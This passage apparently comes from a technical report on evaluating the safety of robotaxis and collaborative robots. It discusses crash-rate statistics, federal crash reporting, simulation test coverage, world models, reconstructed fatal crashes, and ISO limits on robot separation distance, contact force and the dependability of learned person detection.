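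Waymo's car therefore did better than an attentive driver at the same speed, but worse than a careful driver at 10 mph. Which standard is fair depends partly on how fast careful people drive there. Researchers could measure this by recording the speeds of cars passing queues outside schools at drop-off time. Waymo itself endorsed a demanding standard in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), where it sought a benchmark based on how a "nominal safe driver" behaves in particular situations. Near a school, that should include the driver's approach speed.

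### Why a good average can hide a repeated fault

At two million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would have about 70 injury crashes a year. Chance alone could move that total up or down by about 16. A new fault that injured one person every month would add 12, so the annual total might not reveal it.

Many faults never appear in crash statistics. Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, and another blocked a fire engine during the San Francisco blackout, with no reported collisions in either case. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

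Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that net failure rates also do not show concentrations of risk, negligent driving or the transfer of risk from one group to another. For example, a robotaxi service could halve injuries overall while doubling them among wheelchair users, who would have good reason to object.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, says people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles, not by "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. He is right when the question is whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall. A single video proves very little about a crash rate, but it can reveal a fault that engineers can reproduce. After its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Cruise did not need data from millions more miles to know that it should fix its collision software.

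### The federal crash reports

Most of these studies depend on crash reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance. For automated vehicles, companies originally had to report almost any physical contact. In Waymo's reports, 41% of the collisions between vehicles or with fixed objects changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

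An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 raised the property damage threshold for reporting a crash, bringing it closer to the thresholds for police reports. This makes comparison with human drivers easier and reduces trivial reports. But minor contacts can reveal a fault before it injures anyone, and regulators now receive fewer reports of them. The change also complicates comparisons over time, because a drop in reports after June 2025 might reflect the new rule instead of safer driving. The new form also omitted the crash's ZIP code until NHTSA restored that field in September.

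Companies had filed updates and duplicate reports, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. Companies had also redacted nearly all the written accounts at least partly, and some completely. A reader may therefore learn that a car hit something but not what the software detected or why the car failed to stop.

The companies also write these accounts themselves. In 26 crashes, the coded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. Jang's language model, given only the written accounts, classified seven of the 26 correctly. Jang found that the model tended to adopt the operator's framing, even when instructed to consider only the points of contact. Human readers may also adopt that framing.

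Towing records are also an unreliable measure of crash severity, because companies often tow an automated vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even after minor damage. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and location, record injuries on the scale that police use, and prohibit companies from redacting entire crash accounts. With the mileage, outsiders could calculate every operator's crash rate. Fuller accounts would help them identify repeated faults, which a crash rate can hide.

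## Simulation, scenarios and test coverage

Measuring rare harms on the road can take hundreds of millions of miles. They are easier to look for in simulation, where a company can stage near-collisions repeatedly. But even a billion simulated miles are weak evidence of safety if most of them repeat the same easy drive. Testers also need to know what share of possible situations their tests include, which software engineers call coverage.

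### Coverage of ordinary code

For ordinary code, coverage is the share of a program's parts that run during testing:

coverage = parts that ran in at least one test ÷ all parts

Li and colleagues name three parts of a program that coverage commonly measures: instructions, branches (the possible outcomes of each decision) and paths through the program. Suppose a function brakes if an obstacle is less than 10 metres away and otherwise does nothing. If every test obstacle is 50 metres away, the tests cover one of the two branches, and the engineer can see from the 50% score that a test is missing. Full coverage would show only that the tests had run both branches, not that the function was correct, because 10 metres may be the wrong distance.

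Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) say in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a useful coverage measure should never fall when tests are added and should not depend on their order. It should also have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop.

Code coverage is almost useless for testing a neural network. The network does the same arithmetic on every image, so processing one photograph of an empty road runs nearly every line of its code. Its learned behavior is stored in its numerical parameters, often millions of them. Researchers have tried counting the neurons activated, the combinations of scenario parameters tested, or the driving conditions covered instead.

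### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. On a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, three networks reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%, which suggested that even a large test set could leave much of a network untested. A year later, DeepTest applied the idea to networks that steer cars. It added rain, fog or blur to road photographs, favoured changes that raised neuron coverage, and flagged images for which the steering changed sharply although the road had not. It found thousands of errors, but it detected them by comparing steering outputs, so they do not show that neuron coverage helped.

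Researchers then refined the measure. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares six versions. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach.

Later studies cast doubt on neuron coverage as a measure of how well a network has been tested. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many test sets with the number of faults each revealed and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a replication study, confirmed that tests designed to raise coverage find defects less effectively than gradient-based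 tests, which calculate the small change to an image that most increases the network's error. But retraining on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found. Coverage-driven tests may therefore be worth running as a supplement to gradient-based tests, even though the coverage score is a poor measure of safety.

A more elaborate successor measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, but it fails on the basic properties. In an example from Kim and colleagues, two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, a variance of 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test set gets the worse score. The method's inventors avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, varying by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The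 score also has no maximum.

More fundamentally, activating a neuron does not correspond to any task a car must perform. Pictures of adults on clear days might activate nearly every neuron in a pedestrian detector without testing whether it can detect a child in fog.

### Combinations of scenario parameters

Testers can instead describe the situations the car might meet. Suppose a scenario for a crossing pedestrian has ten parameters, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and size, the lighting and the rain, and each parameter has five values. Testing every combination takes:

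5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 tests

A thousand computers would need about a week to run ten million simulations that take one minute each. A large company could afford that, but testing every combination with five more parameters, each with five possible values, would take nearly 60 years.

Pairwise testing is a less demanding standard that requires every value of each parameter to appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 in total. One test covers 45 of these, so the theoretical minimum is 25 tests, and a few dozen are enough in practice. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019) gives a small example with four car speeds, three starting positions and four pedestrian speeds. Testing every combination would take 48 tests, but 16 cover every pair.

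*ComOpT* (2021) builds such a test set one scenario at a time. After a sunny drive straight ahead on a straight road, the next scenario might be a U-turn in the rain at a T-junction, because that adds three new pairs of conditions. The method also excludes impossible combinations, such as a left turn where the road has no junction. It found numerous failures in Apollo, Baidu's openly available driving software, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022).

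Pairwise testing works well if one or two particular conditions are enough to trigger most faults. The Tempe crash nearly fits this pattern, since the woman was pushing a bicycle and crossing away from a crosswalk. A pairwise suite would have included that combination if somebody had listed "pushing a bicycle" as a test value.

Tests can miss faults that need three particular conditions. The ten parameters have 15,000 three-way combinations of values, and one test covers 120 of them. Forty tests therefore cover at most 4,800, or 32%, and will probably miss a fault that needs one specific combination. Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian needed at least three conditions: a person lying against the bumper, one leg raised, and an error in the map. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 125 tests, which is still little work in simulation. Some faults need four conditions, however, so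 *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends adding random tests.

Pairwise testing also misses faults between the chosen values. A suite that tests speeds of 20, 30 and 40 mph will not reveal a failure that occurs only at 34. Testers can often assume that ordinary machinery behaves alike in nearby cases, but this is risky with driving systems trained by machine learning. Li and colleagues cite work in which autopilots passed a test, then failed it after the researchers rotated the whole layout on the map. In Li and colleagues' own tests, an autopilot called LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres away, but waited when they added a second car 10 metres behind the first. The second car should have made no difference, although waiting was harmless in this case.

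The autopilots that passed a hard test but failed an easier one were mainly end-to-end systems. All four end-to-end systems had safety failures of this kind in at least one type of scenario, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests. Only one of the four modular systems did, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. These rates would be alarming in a commercial robotaxi, but the systems tested were research and open-source ones.

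### Coverage of the operational design domain

Coverage of the operational design domain is the share of its listed conditions that the tests include. Random driving covers these conditions slowly. Li and colleagues note that CARLA, a widely used open simulator, has only two roundabouts on its ten built-in maps. A car on random routes will therefore seldom meet one. Testers have to choose road layouts deliberately, from maps, crash reports or a systematic list of ways to join pieces of road.

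Counting every condition equally gives a rare one the same weight as a common one. Developers can weight the conditions by how often cars will meet them:

exposure coverage = expected miles in tested conditions ÷ all expected miles

If tests cover the conditions in which a fleet does 99% of its driving, a fleet that drives two million miles a week still drives 20,000 of them in untested conditions, which are probably stranger and more dangerous than the tested ones. A sensible measure of coverage would weight conditions by possible harm as well as by miles driven.

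The coverage result also depends on how finely the scenario list divides driving conditions. In February, Waymo (2026) published a simulated drive into a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Two months later, one of its cars drove into a flood on a faster road in San Antonio. If a list has a single entry for "flooded road", the cul-de-sac test covers it. A pairwise suite that included both water and speed limits would also have required a test of a flood on a fast road. Waymo may have simulated one, but it has not said publicly whether it did.

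### Searching for danger

Most random scenarios are uneventful, so researchers use search algorithms to find the dangerous ones. A typical search has five steps:

1. Describe a scenario as a list of parameters, such as the other vehicles' positions and speeds.
2. Run it in the simulator with the driving software in control of the car.
3. Score the danger, for example by the shortest time to collision.
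4. Keep the most dangerous scenarios, and change them slightly or combine parts of two.
5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If another car cuts in 20 metres ahead while travelling 5 m/s slower, the time to collision is four seconds. The search algorithm tries gaps of 25 and 12 metres, keeps the 12-metre version because its time to collision is only 2.4 seconds, and continues from there. Eventually it reaches a gap of three metres, and the cars crash. Nobody could have prevented this collision, because a driver who took half a second to react would have only half a metre left in which to lose 5 m/s.

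Other vehicles are often responsible for the crashes that search tools generate. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 crashes generated by AV-Fuzzer, an early search tool, in which other vehicles were responsible for 151. For DriveFuzz, another tool, the figure was 10 of 31. Searches can also keep finding the same kind of crash. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) found that AV-Fuzzer's collisions were mostly of one type. It proposes searching first for a wide variety of conflicts, and only then for ways to turn them into collisions.

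Newer tools choose their starting points more carefully. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a tool that forecasts which moments in a simulated drive are close to a failure and varies the scenario around them. In tests on InterFuser, an end-to-end research system, this produced 57 collisions from 174 risky moments, compared with 19 from 181 when moments were chosen only by the distance between vehicles. An exhaustive search found more collisions in total but was less efficient.

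*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) replaces the mutation step of a genetic search with two language models. One writes scenarios, and a more capable one suggests a new direction when the search stops making progress. On a highway map in CARLA, about 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for a conventional genetic search. But the conventional search found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 against 136, though its results varied more.

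The researchers also estimated how many of the collisions were avoidable. With CARLA's built-in autopilot, the share was about 40% under one rule for the car's speed and 80% under another. They counted a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in its last two seconds, the car had five metres of free space to one side or a clear distance ahead greater than:

speed² ÷ (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

This test may overstate the avoidable share because it allows no reaction time. When another car cuts in, the road ahead may also have been clear until just before, so the driver had no reason to brake earlier. Ghazal and colleagues call the measure weak evidence of a correctable fault. CARLA's autopilot is also much simpler than a commercial system.

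Crashes found by a search algorithm can't be used to estimate a crash rate, because the algorithm deliberately makes traffic dangerous. *TeraSim* (2025) instead simulated ordinary traffic, with dangerous events meant to occur at natural rates. In about 6,000 runs, the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles. The average human rate in the comparison was once every 540,000 miles, so the planner crashed more than 2,000 times as often, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of everything around it. Simulated drivers who behave worse than real ones could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it, because it is so large.

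### The gap between simulator and road

The direct way to measure the reality gap, the difference between simulator and road, is to run the same scenario in both and compare the results. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) does this using a small-scale car with a camera and lidar. It compares pure simulation, two setups that combine the physical car with simulation, and fully real driving. The study measured separately whether the car carried out commands in the same way, whether its sensors received similar data, and whether its resulting behaviour matched. Some failures occurred in one setup but not another, and the separate measurements helped explain why. Tests with a miniature car indoors reveal little about tyre grip at 40 mph, but the method would work at full scale.

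How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on the test. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator can be good enough for testing a planner but unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. One shortcut is to simulate perfect perception and then apply a correction factor to the results. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) calls this too simple. A correction factor spreads perception errors evenly, whereas real errors cluster in particular situations, such as a child in fog.

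Engineers take simulated failures to a closed track to see whether they are real. If 15 of 20 recur, the other five were false alarms. To learn how often the simulator misses a failure, engineers must also test scenarios there that the car passed in simulation. If two of 100 randomly chosen passes fail on the track, a library of a million simulated passes may contain about 20,000 wrong ones. Waymo checks its simulator's assumptions on a closed course, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, but has not published how often simulated passes fail there.

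### Learned world models

Some newer simulators are world models, neural networks that generate what a car's sensors would receive next, given what they have received so far and what the car does. Waymo's version builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather or add a road user by describing the change in a sentence. They can also send the car down a different route from the one in a recording, which causes visual breakdowns in simulators that only reconstruct recorded scenes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a similar system that supplies generated scenes to Xiaomi's driving software.

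*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, warns that a visually perfect generated video may be physically impossible, and that a model that scores well on image generation may drift badly once a driving system starts to interact with it.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the training data. World models are trained mostly on recordings of ordinary driving, in which people rarely swerve hard or brake too late. Driving software under test may do either, and the model then has to predict the results of actions that are rare in its training data. For example, most recorded cars that brake for a pedestrian stop in time, so a world model might show a car stopping in time even when it braked too late, and the test would miss the failure.

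The researchers compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and the one with better image quality was worse at following the car's commanded actions. They propose that a world model should pass several checks before anyone relies on its results. It should respond correctly to the car's actions, reject conditions outside its training data, and let engineers distinguish its errors from the driving software's. A pass in simulation would count as evidence of safety only after measurements showed that the model's results predict results on the road. These requirements are demanding, but engineers already require as much of conventional simulators.

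*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares a planner's output on real camera frames with its output on the simulator's versions of the same frames. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop matched in 99.0% of frames. The simulated images therefore had little effect on the planner. But the comparison covers only scenes that a camera had already recorded, so it cannot show whether simulated road users react realistically when the car does something new.

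### Replaying fatal crashes

Developers can also reconstruct real crashes and replace one of the drivers with their software. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. It excluded cases with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, unmapped roads or speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72 crashes. Waymo's software replaced the driver who made the first unexpected move (the initiator) in 52 simulations and the driver who had to react (the responder) in 39.

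| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The improvement in the four less severe crashes varied widely. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph.

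The responder results are better evidence of the software's skill than its perfect score as initiator. The initiating drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic, and software that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids most such crashes by design. As responder, the software avoided 20 of the 32 crashes without hard braking or swerving, which suggests that it usually slowed early.

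Some of the study's assumptions count against Waymo. The other driver never tried to avoid the collision, and the researchers ran each case five times and used the worst result. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo was involved. Other assumptions help the company. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, so the simulations could easily have missed a fault like Uber's unstable labels. The simulations left out most of the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the car's view. The study used essentially one reconstruction per crash, drawn from police records, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in speed or position could have reversed some outcomes.

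Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, did a similar study of fatal crashes between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. It examined 32 collisions and judged 29 relevant to its operations, according to Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023). *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) reports that Aurora's software would have prevented all 29. But in every simulation the software took the role of the vehicle that started the crash, and Waymo's software also prevented every crash in that role. Aurora's account gives few details of the method, so it is much weaker evidence than Waymo's study.

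Both studies start with crashes that people caused, so they leave out crashes that a person would avoid but the software would not, such as one in which a car mistakes a pedestrian for a stationary object. Replays can therefore show that an automated driver would prevent many of the crashes people cause, but not how it would change the total number of deaths.

### What a simulator leaves out

The strongest reason to simulate is that it puts nobody at risk. No company could ethically drive a real lorry the wrong way at a test vehicle with people inside, but a simulator can run that scenario thousands of times, and again after every software update. Beuse adds that one of Aurora's lorries made room for another that merged too early, after its software had trained on similar situations in simulation. One event is little evidence of how well the training worked, but it shows that the simulated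 situation was realistic.

Critics can reply that a simulator contains only what its makers imagined or recorded. World models weaken this objection. Genie 3 learned from a huge variety of videos unrelated to Waymo's fleet, so it can produce an elephant on the road or a tumbleweed the size of a car. But an engineer still has to request such scenes, and a search algorithm varies only the parameters it is given. Neither method would have revealed Cruise's fault unless a tester had thought to simulate a pedestrian beneath the car.

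Waymo considers every collision it observes, on the road or in crash databases, for its library of test scenarios. This helps prevent repeats, but only after the first event has happened. Developers could also use the same data to measure the library's coverage, by counting how many new events have no close match in it. If 10 of the next 200 near-collisions have no match, the library is probably missing about 5% of the near-collisions the cars now meet. This estimate would still miss dangers too rare to appear among 200 events.

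## How collaborative robots are kept safe around people

Tests of robots, like tests of cars, can miss dangers that nobody thought of. But engineers can limit a robot's speed or force, or keep it far enough from people, so that it does little harm even when the rest of its software is wrong. A robot arm can often work slowly, or stop whenever someone comes near. Carmakers mostly lack this protection because a car has to travel fast enough to kill in order to be useful.

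### An application, not a machine

Industrial robots have had an international safety standard, ISO 10218, since 2006. In 2016, a supplement, ISO/TS 15066, added methods and limits for robots that share space with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 edition of the standard with the 2025 edition, which absorbed the supplement. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and uses "collaborative" only for an application, meaning the arm together with its tool, task and surroundings. An arm with rounded edges may be harmless with an empty gripper but dangerous when it holds a screwdriver. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) warns that people who believe such arms are safe by design may not control the risks properly.

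The United States has adapted the new edition of ISO 10218 as its own standard, R15.06-2025 (van der Hoeven, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, 2025). ISO 10218 covers only industrial sites and excludes robots for homes, medical care and serving the public.

Engineers can protect people in four ways, which they often combine. With a monitored stop, the robot stands still while anyone is in its workspace, and a protective function checks that it does not move. In hand guiding, a person steers the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring measures the distance between the robot and the nearest person and slows or stops the robot before it can touch them. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force too low to injure.

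### How far away a person must be

For separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before a person walking towards it arrives. ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for the distance this requires, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes it binding. In the notation of Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the required distance. S_h is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and S_s is its stopping distance. C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

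If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The last three terms come to 0.2 metres in total:

S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m

S_r = 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

S_p = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

Now suppose a learned vision system replaces the sensor and takes 0.3 seconds longer to report the person. Both the person and the robot keep moving during that time, so the distance grows by:

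0.3 × (1.6 + 1.0) = 0.78 m

The robot now needs 1.87 metres, and the area of floor around it that people must stay out of almost triples.

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tested four deep-learning methods of finding people in camera images. They flashed a light bulb in front of the camera and timed how long the robot took to slow to its reduced speed. The worst delays ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 0.49 to 1.30 metres. The methods also misjudged where people were, so the best needed an allowance of about 0.15 metres for errors in depth, and the worst needed 0.77 metres in one direction.

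With the slowest detector, the robot finished its task in 22.8 seconds on average, compared with 27.0 with a laser scanner. The detector saved time because it could measure the distance to each part of the body, while the scanner's rules added a large fixed margin. But the trial involved only one person and one task, and the software failed to detect the person in some poses. The trial is reasonable evidence that learned vision can save time, but it does not show that the technology is safe enough.

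The formula also depends on accurate stopping figures. In an example for a robot arm moving at 5 m/s, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of only 23.6 centimetres, before adding the sensor's own margins. The example assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. But an arm braking steadily from 5 m/s to a stop in 0.1 seconds would travel 25 centimetres, more than the whole calculated distance. Engineers should therefore measure the arm's stopping time and distance at full speed with its heaviest load.

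### How fast a robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting needs a different calculation, because the robot may still be moving when it touches the person. Zanella and colleagues derive the permitted speed by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for soft tissue. The robot's movement compresses the spring, and the force peaks when both masses are moving at the same speed. Setting the energy lost by the masses equal to the energy in the spring gives:

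½ × μ × v² = F² ÷ (2 × k), so v = F ÷ √(μk)

Here v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, F is the force limit for that part of the body, and k is the stiffness of its tissue. The reduced mass, μ, combines the effective masses of the body part (m_H) and the robot (m_R):

1 ÷ μ = 1 ÷ m_H + 1 ÷ m_R

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the standard's values. For a hand, F is 140 N, k is 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) and m_H is 0.6 kg. The standard estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 12 kg:

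μ = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ 0.6 + 1 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.57 kg

v = 140 ÷ √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 0.68 m/s

The standard lets the force limit double for contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. The doubled limit would allow a speed of 1.35 m/s. A hand lying on a table, however, cannot move away, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite, and the reduced mass μ rises to the robot's full 12 kg.

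| Hand | Force limit | μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to move, brief contact | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Trapped, brief contact | 280 N | 12 kg | 0.30 m/s |
| Trapped, sustained contact | 140 N | 12 kg | 0.15 m/s |

The supplement was unclear about which row to use. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that one passage defines the two kinds of contact by whether the person can recoil, while another also uses how long the contact lasts. Many modern arms back away as soon as they detect a collision, so they may squeeze a trapped hand only briefly. An engineer could classify that contact as brief, use the hand's ordinary mass, and set the robot to 1.35 m/s. In this model, the force on the trapped hand would then be about 1,280 N, more than four times the limit.

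The 2025 edition helps catch such mistakes by requiring engineers to measure force and pressure in the finished application. Bricher and Müller did this for their own robot and limited its speed to 0.10 m/s near the hands and 0.05 m/s near the skull. Their limit for the hands is close to the figure in the bottom row of the table, which suggests that engineers should normally assume trapped contact at a workbench.

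The safe-speed calculation is unreliable for sharp tools. Zanella and colleagues note that the force limits typically assume a contact area of up to 1 cm², and that the safe speed falls in proportion to the area. A screwdriver tip of 2 mm² has a fiftieth of that area, which would cut the safe speed from 0.68 m/s to about 0.014 m/s. Even that speed may not be safe, because a tip can pierce the skin instead of compressing it like a spring. ISO/TS 15066 states that people should avoid sharp contact in all cases.

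A trapped head poses a similar problem. The formula gives the head an effective mass of 4.4 kg and assumes it can move away, but a head against a wall cannot. The formula also leaves out the arm's motors, which may keep pushing after the impact. A force limit for the forehead or cheek also does not protect an eye. The 2025 edition therefore requires a separate assessment of any contact with the face or head.

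### Where the pain limits come from

The pressure limits in the standard come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small metal block against 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body until each person felt the first slight pain. The standard uses the 75th percentile of these thresholds, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit.

The force limits have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes them as estimates from earlier literature, meant to serve until better data became available. Behrens and colleagues collected such data from 112 people, using a slow clamp for trapped contact and a pendulum for impacts. For blunt clamping, they propose 120 to 160 N on the hand, which agrees well with the standard's 140 N, but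 only 60 to 80 N on the chest, against 140 N in the standard, and 60 N on the abdomen, against 110 N. Since the permitted speed is proportional to the force, their chest limits would roughly halve the permitted speed.

The impact limits for blunt contact averaged 1.8 times the clamping limits, so doubling the clamping limit for brief contact is about right overall. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. A single tested point may also not represent the region around it well, because pain sensitivity varies over short distances. The proposed limits for the neck muscle are estimates, because the physicians involved considered testing it too dangerous for the nearby nerves.

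The Mainz data may also have problems. Behrens and colleagues point out that the reported abdominal pressure of 335 N/cm² does not fit the reported force of 36 N, because producing that pressure on soft tissue should require about ten times as much force.

These weaknesses matter more for pain than for injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the standard's limits, but that people could bear more than the limits allow. Very few of those who reached their maximum had even minor bruises. A blunt robot that stays within the limits will probably not injure a healthy adult, but it may well cause pain. The 2025 edition of the standard did not change the limits.

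### Failures per hour and errors per frame

All these methods rely on a safety-rated function to stop or slow the robot, meaning one that engineers have built and assessed to a stated maximum rate of dangerous failure. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades these functions by performance level, from PL a to PL e, and a related scheme uses safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 10218 now requires PL d or SIL 2 for robots that weigh more than 10 kg, can exert more than 50 N or can move faster than 250 mm/s, which includes most factory arms. At that level, a function must fail dangerously less than once per million hours, or once in 114 years of continuous use. Smaller, slower robots need only PL b or SIL 1.

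A learned detector's error rate can't be compared directly with the permitted rate of dangerous failures, because not every error is dangerous. Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second and its software misses a visible person in 1% of them. The software would make 1,080 errors an hour, about a billion times the permitted rate of dangerous failures. However, a person walks only about 5 centimetres between images, so a single miss does no harm if the next image corrects it.

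A more generous calculation is just as misleading. If only ten misses in a row were dangerous, and each miss were independent of the last, the chance of such a run would be:

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If misses were independent, a robot processing 108,000 images an hour would on average run for longer than the age of the universe before this happened. But they are not independent, because software that fails to recognise a kneeling worker in one image will probably keep failing until the worker stands up. If somebody kneels in such a pose beside the moving robot once every 160 working hours, that alone amounts to 6,250 dangerous failures per million hours. The detector could still score above 99%, because people seldom kneel.

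The useful figure is therefore how often people get into situations where the detector persistently misses them. Per-image scores don't measure this, and measuring it directly takes a long time. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one per million hours requires three million hours without a failure, or 125 days of continuous operation in 1,000 robot cells. Retraining the network would restart the count.

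Engineers avoid such a trial for an ordinary protective device by calculating its failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. They add duplicate circuits and self-checks that stop the robot when a part breaks. But the self-checks find no fault when a neural network fails to detect a kneeling worker, because no part has broken. A second camera using the same network may also miss the worker.

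Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, argue that safety standards expect identical inputs to produce identical outputs, and that learned systems may not meet this expectation. Once trained, a network usually can. The harder problem is that nobody can list in advance the inputs for which its output is wrong.

A laser scanner can protect people without having to recognise them. It measures distances and stops the robot if anything large enough enters the protected area. Because it treats every such object as a possible person, it also stops for a trolley. Uber's software, by contrast, treated objects it could not classify as stationary.

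Designers usually use learned vision for tasks other than protecting people. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), cameras record where people spend time around a robot, and software uses this data to propose better safety zones. A laser scanner still protects people. If the cameras overlook someone, the proposed layout may be inefficient, but the scanner will still stop the robot, as long as someone has checked the new zones against the distance formula.

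The sensor maker Sick separates the two tasks similarly. Its safeVisionary2 camera, which measures distances in three dimensions, is certified to PL c, one level below PL d, according to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*. Sick offers another camera, which uses AI to classify people, for assessing hazards and giving selective warnings, according to its *Visionary A-Assist*.

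### Attempts to certify learned detection

Some developers are trying to use learned detection in the protective function itself. In 2025 Invanta announced a SIL 1 certificate for a camera that uses AI to detect people near machinery and stop the machines, and described the camera as the first sensor of its kind to obtain one (*Safer industry thanks to AI*, 2025). The certificate shows that an assessor can accept learned detection in a protective device. But SIL 1 allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures as SIL 2, so the camera alone would not meet the level that ISO 10218 sets for most factory arms.

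Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems are more cautious. Their *PROTECT* project is building a prototype that detects people with cameras so that they can work beside robots. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (April 2026), Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues set out the steps for making such a system dependable. They borrowed the development process from ISO/PAS 8800, a document about AI in road vehicles, and wrote that technical and legal obstacles still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical settings. Given Invanta's certificate, that claim is too broad, but it is still a fair description of the higher safety levels.

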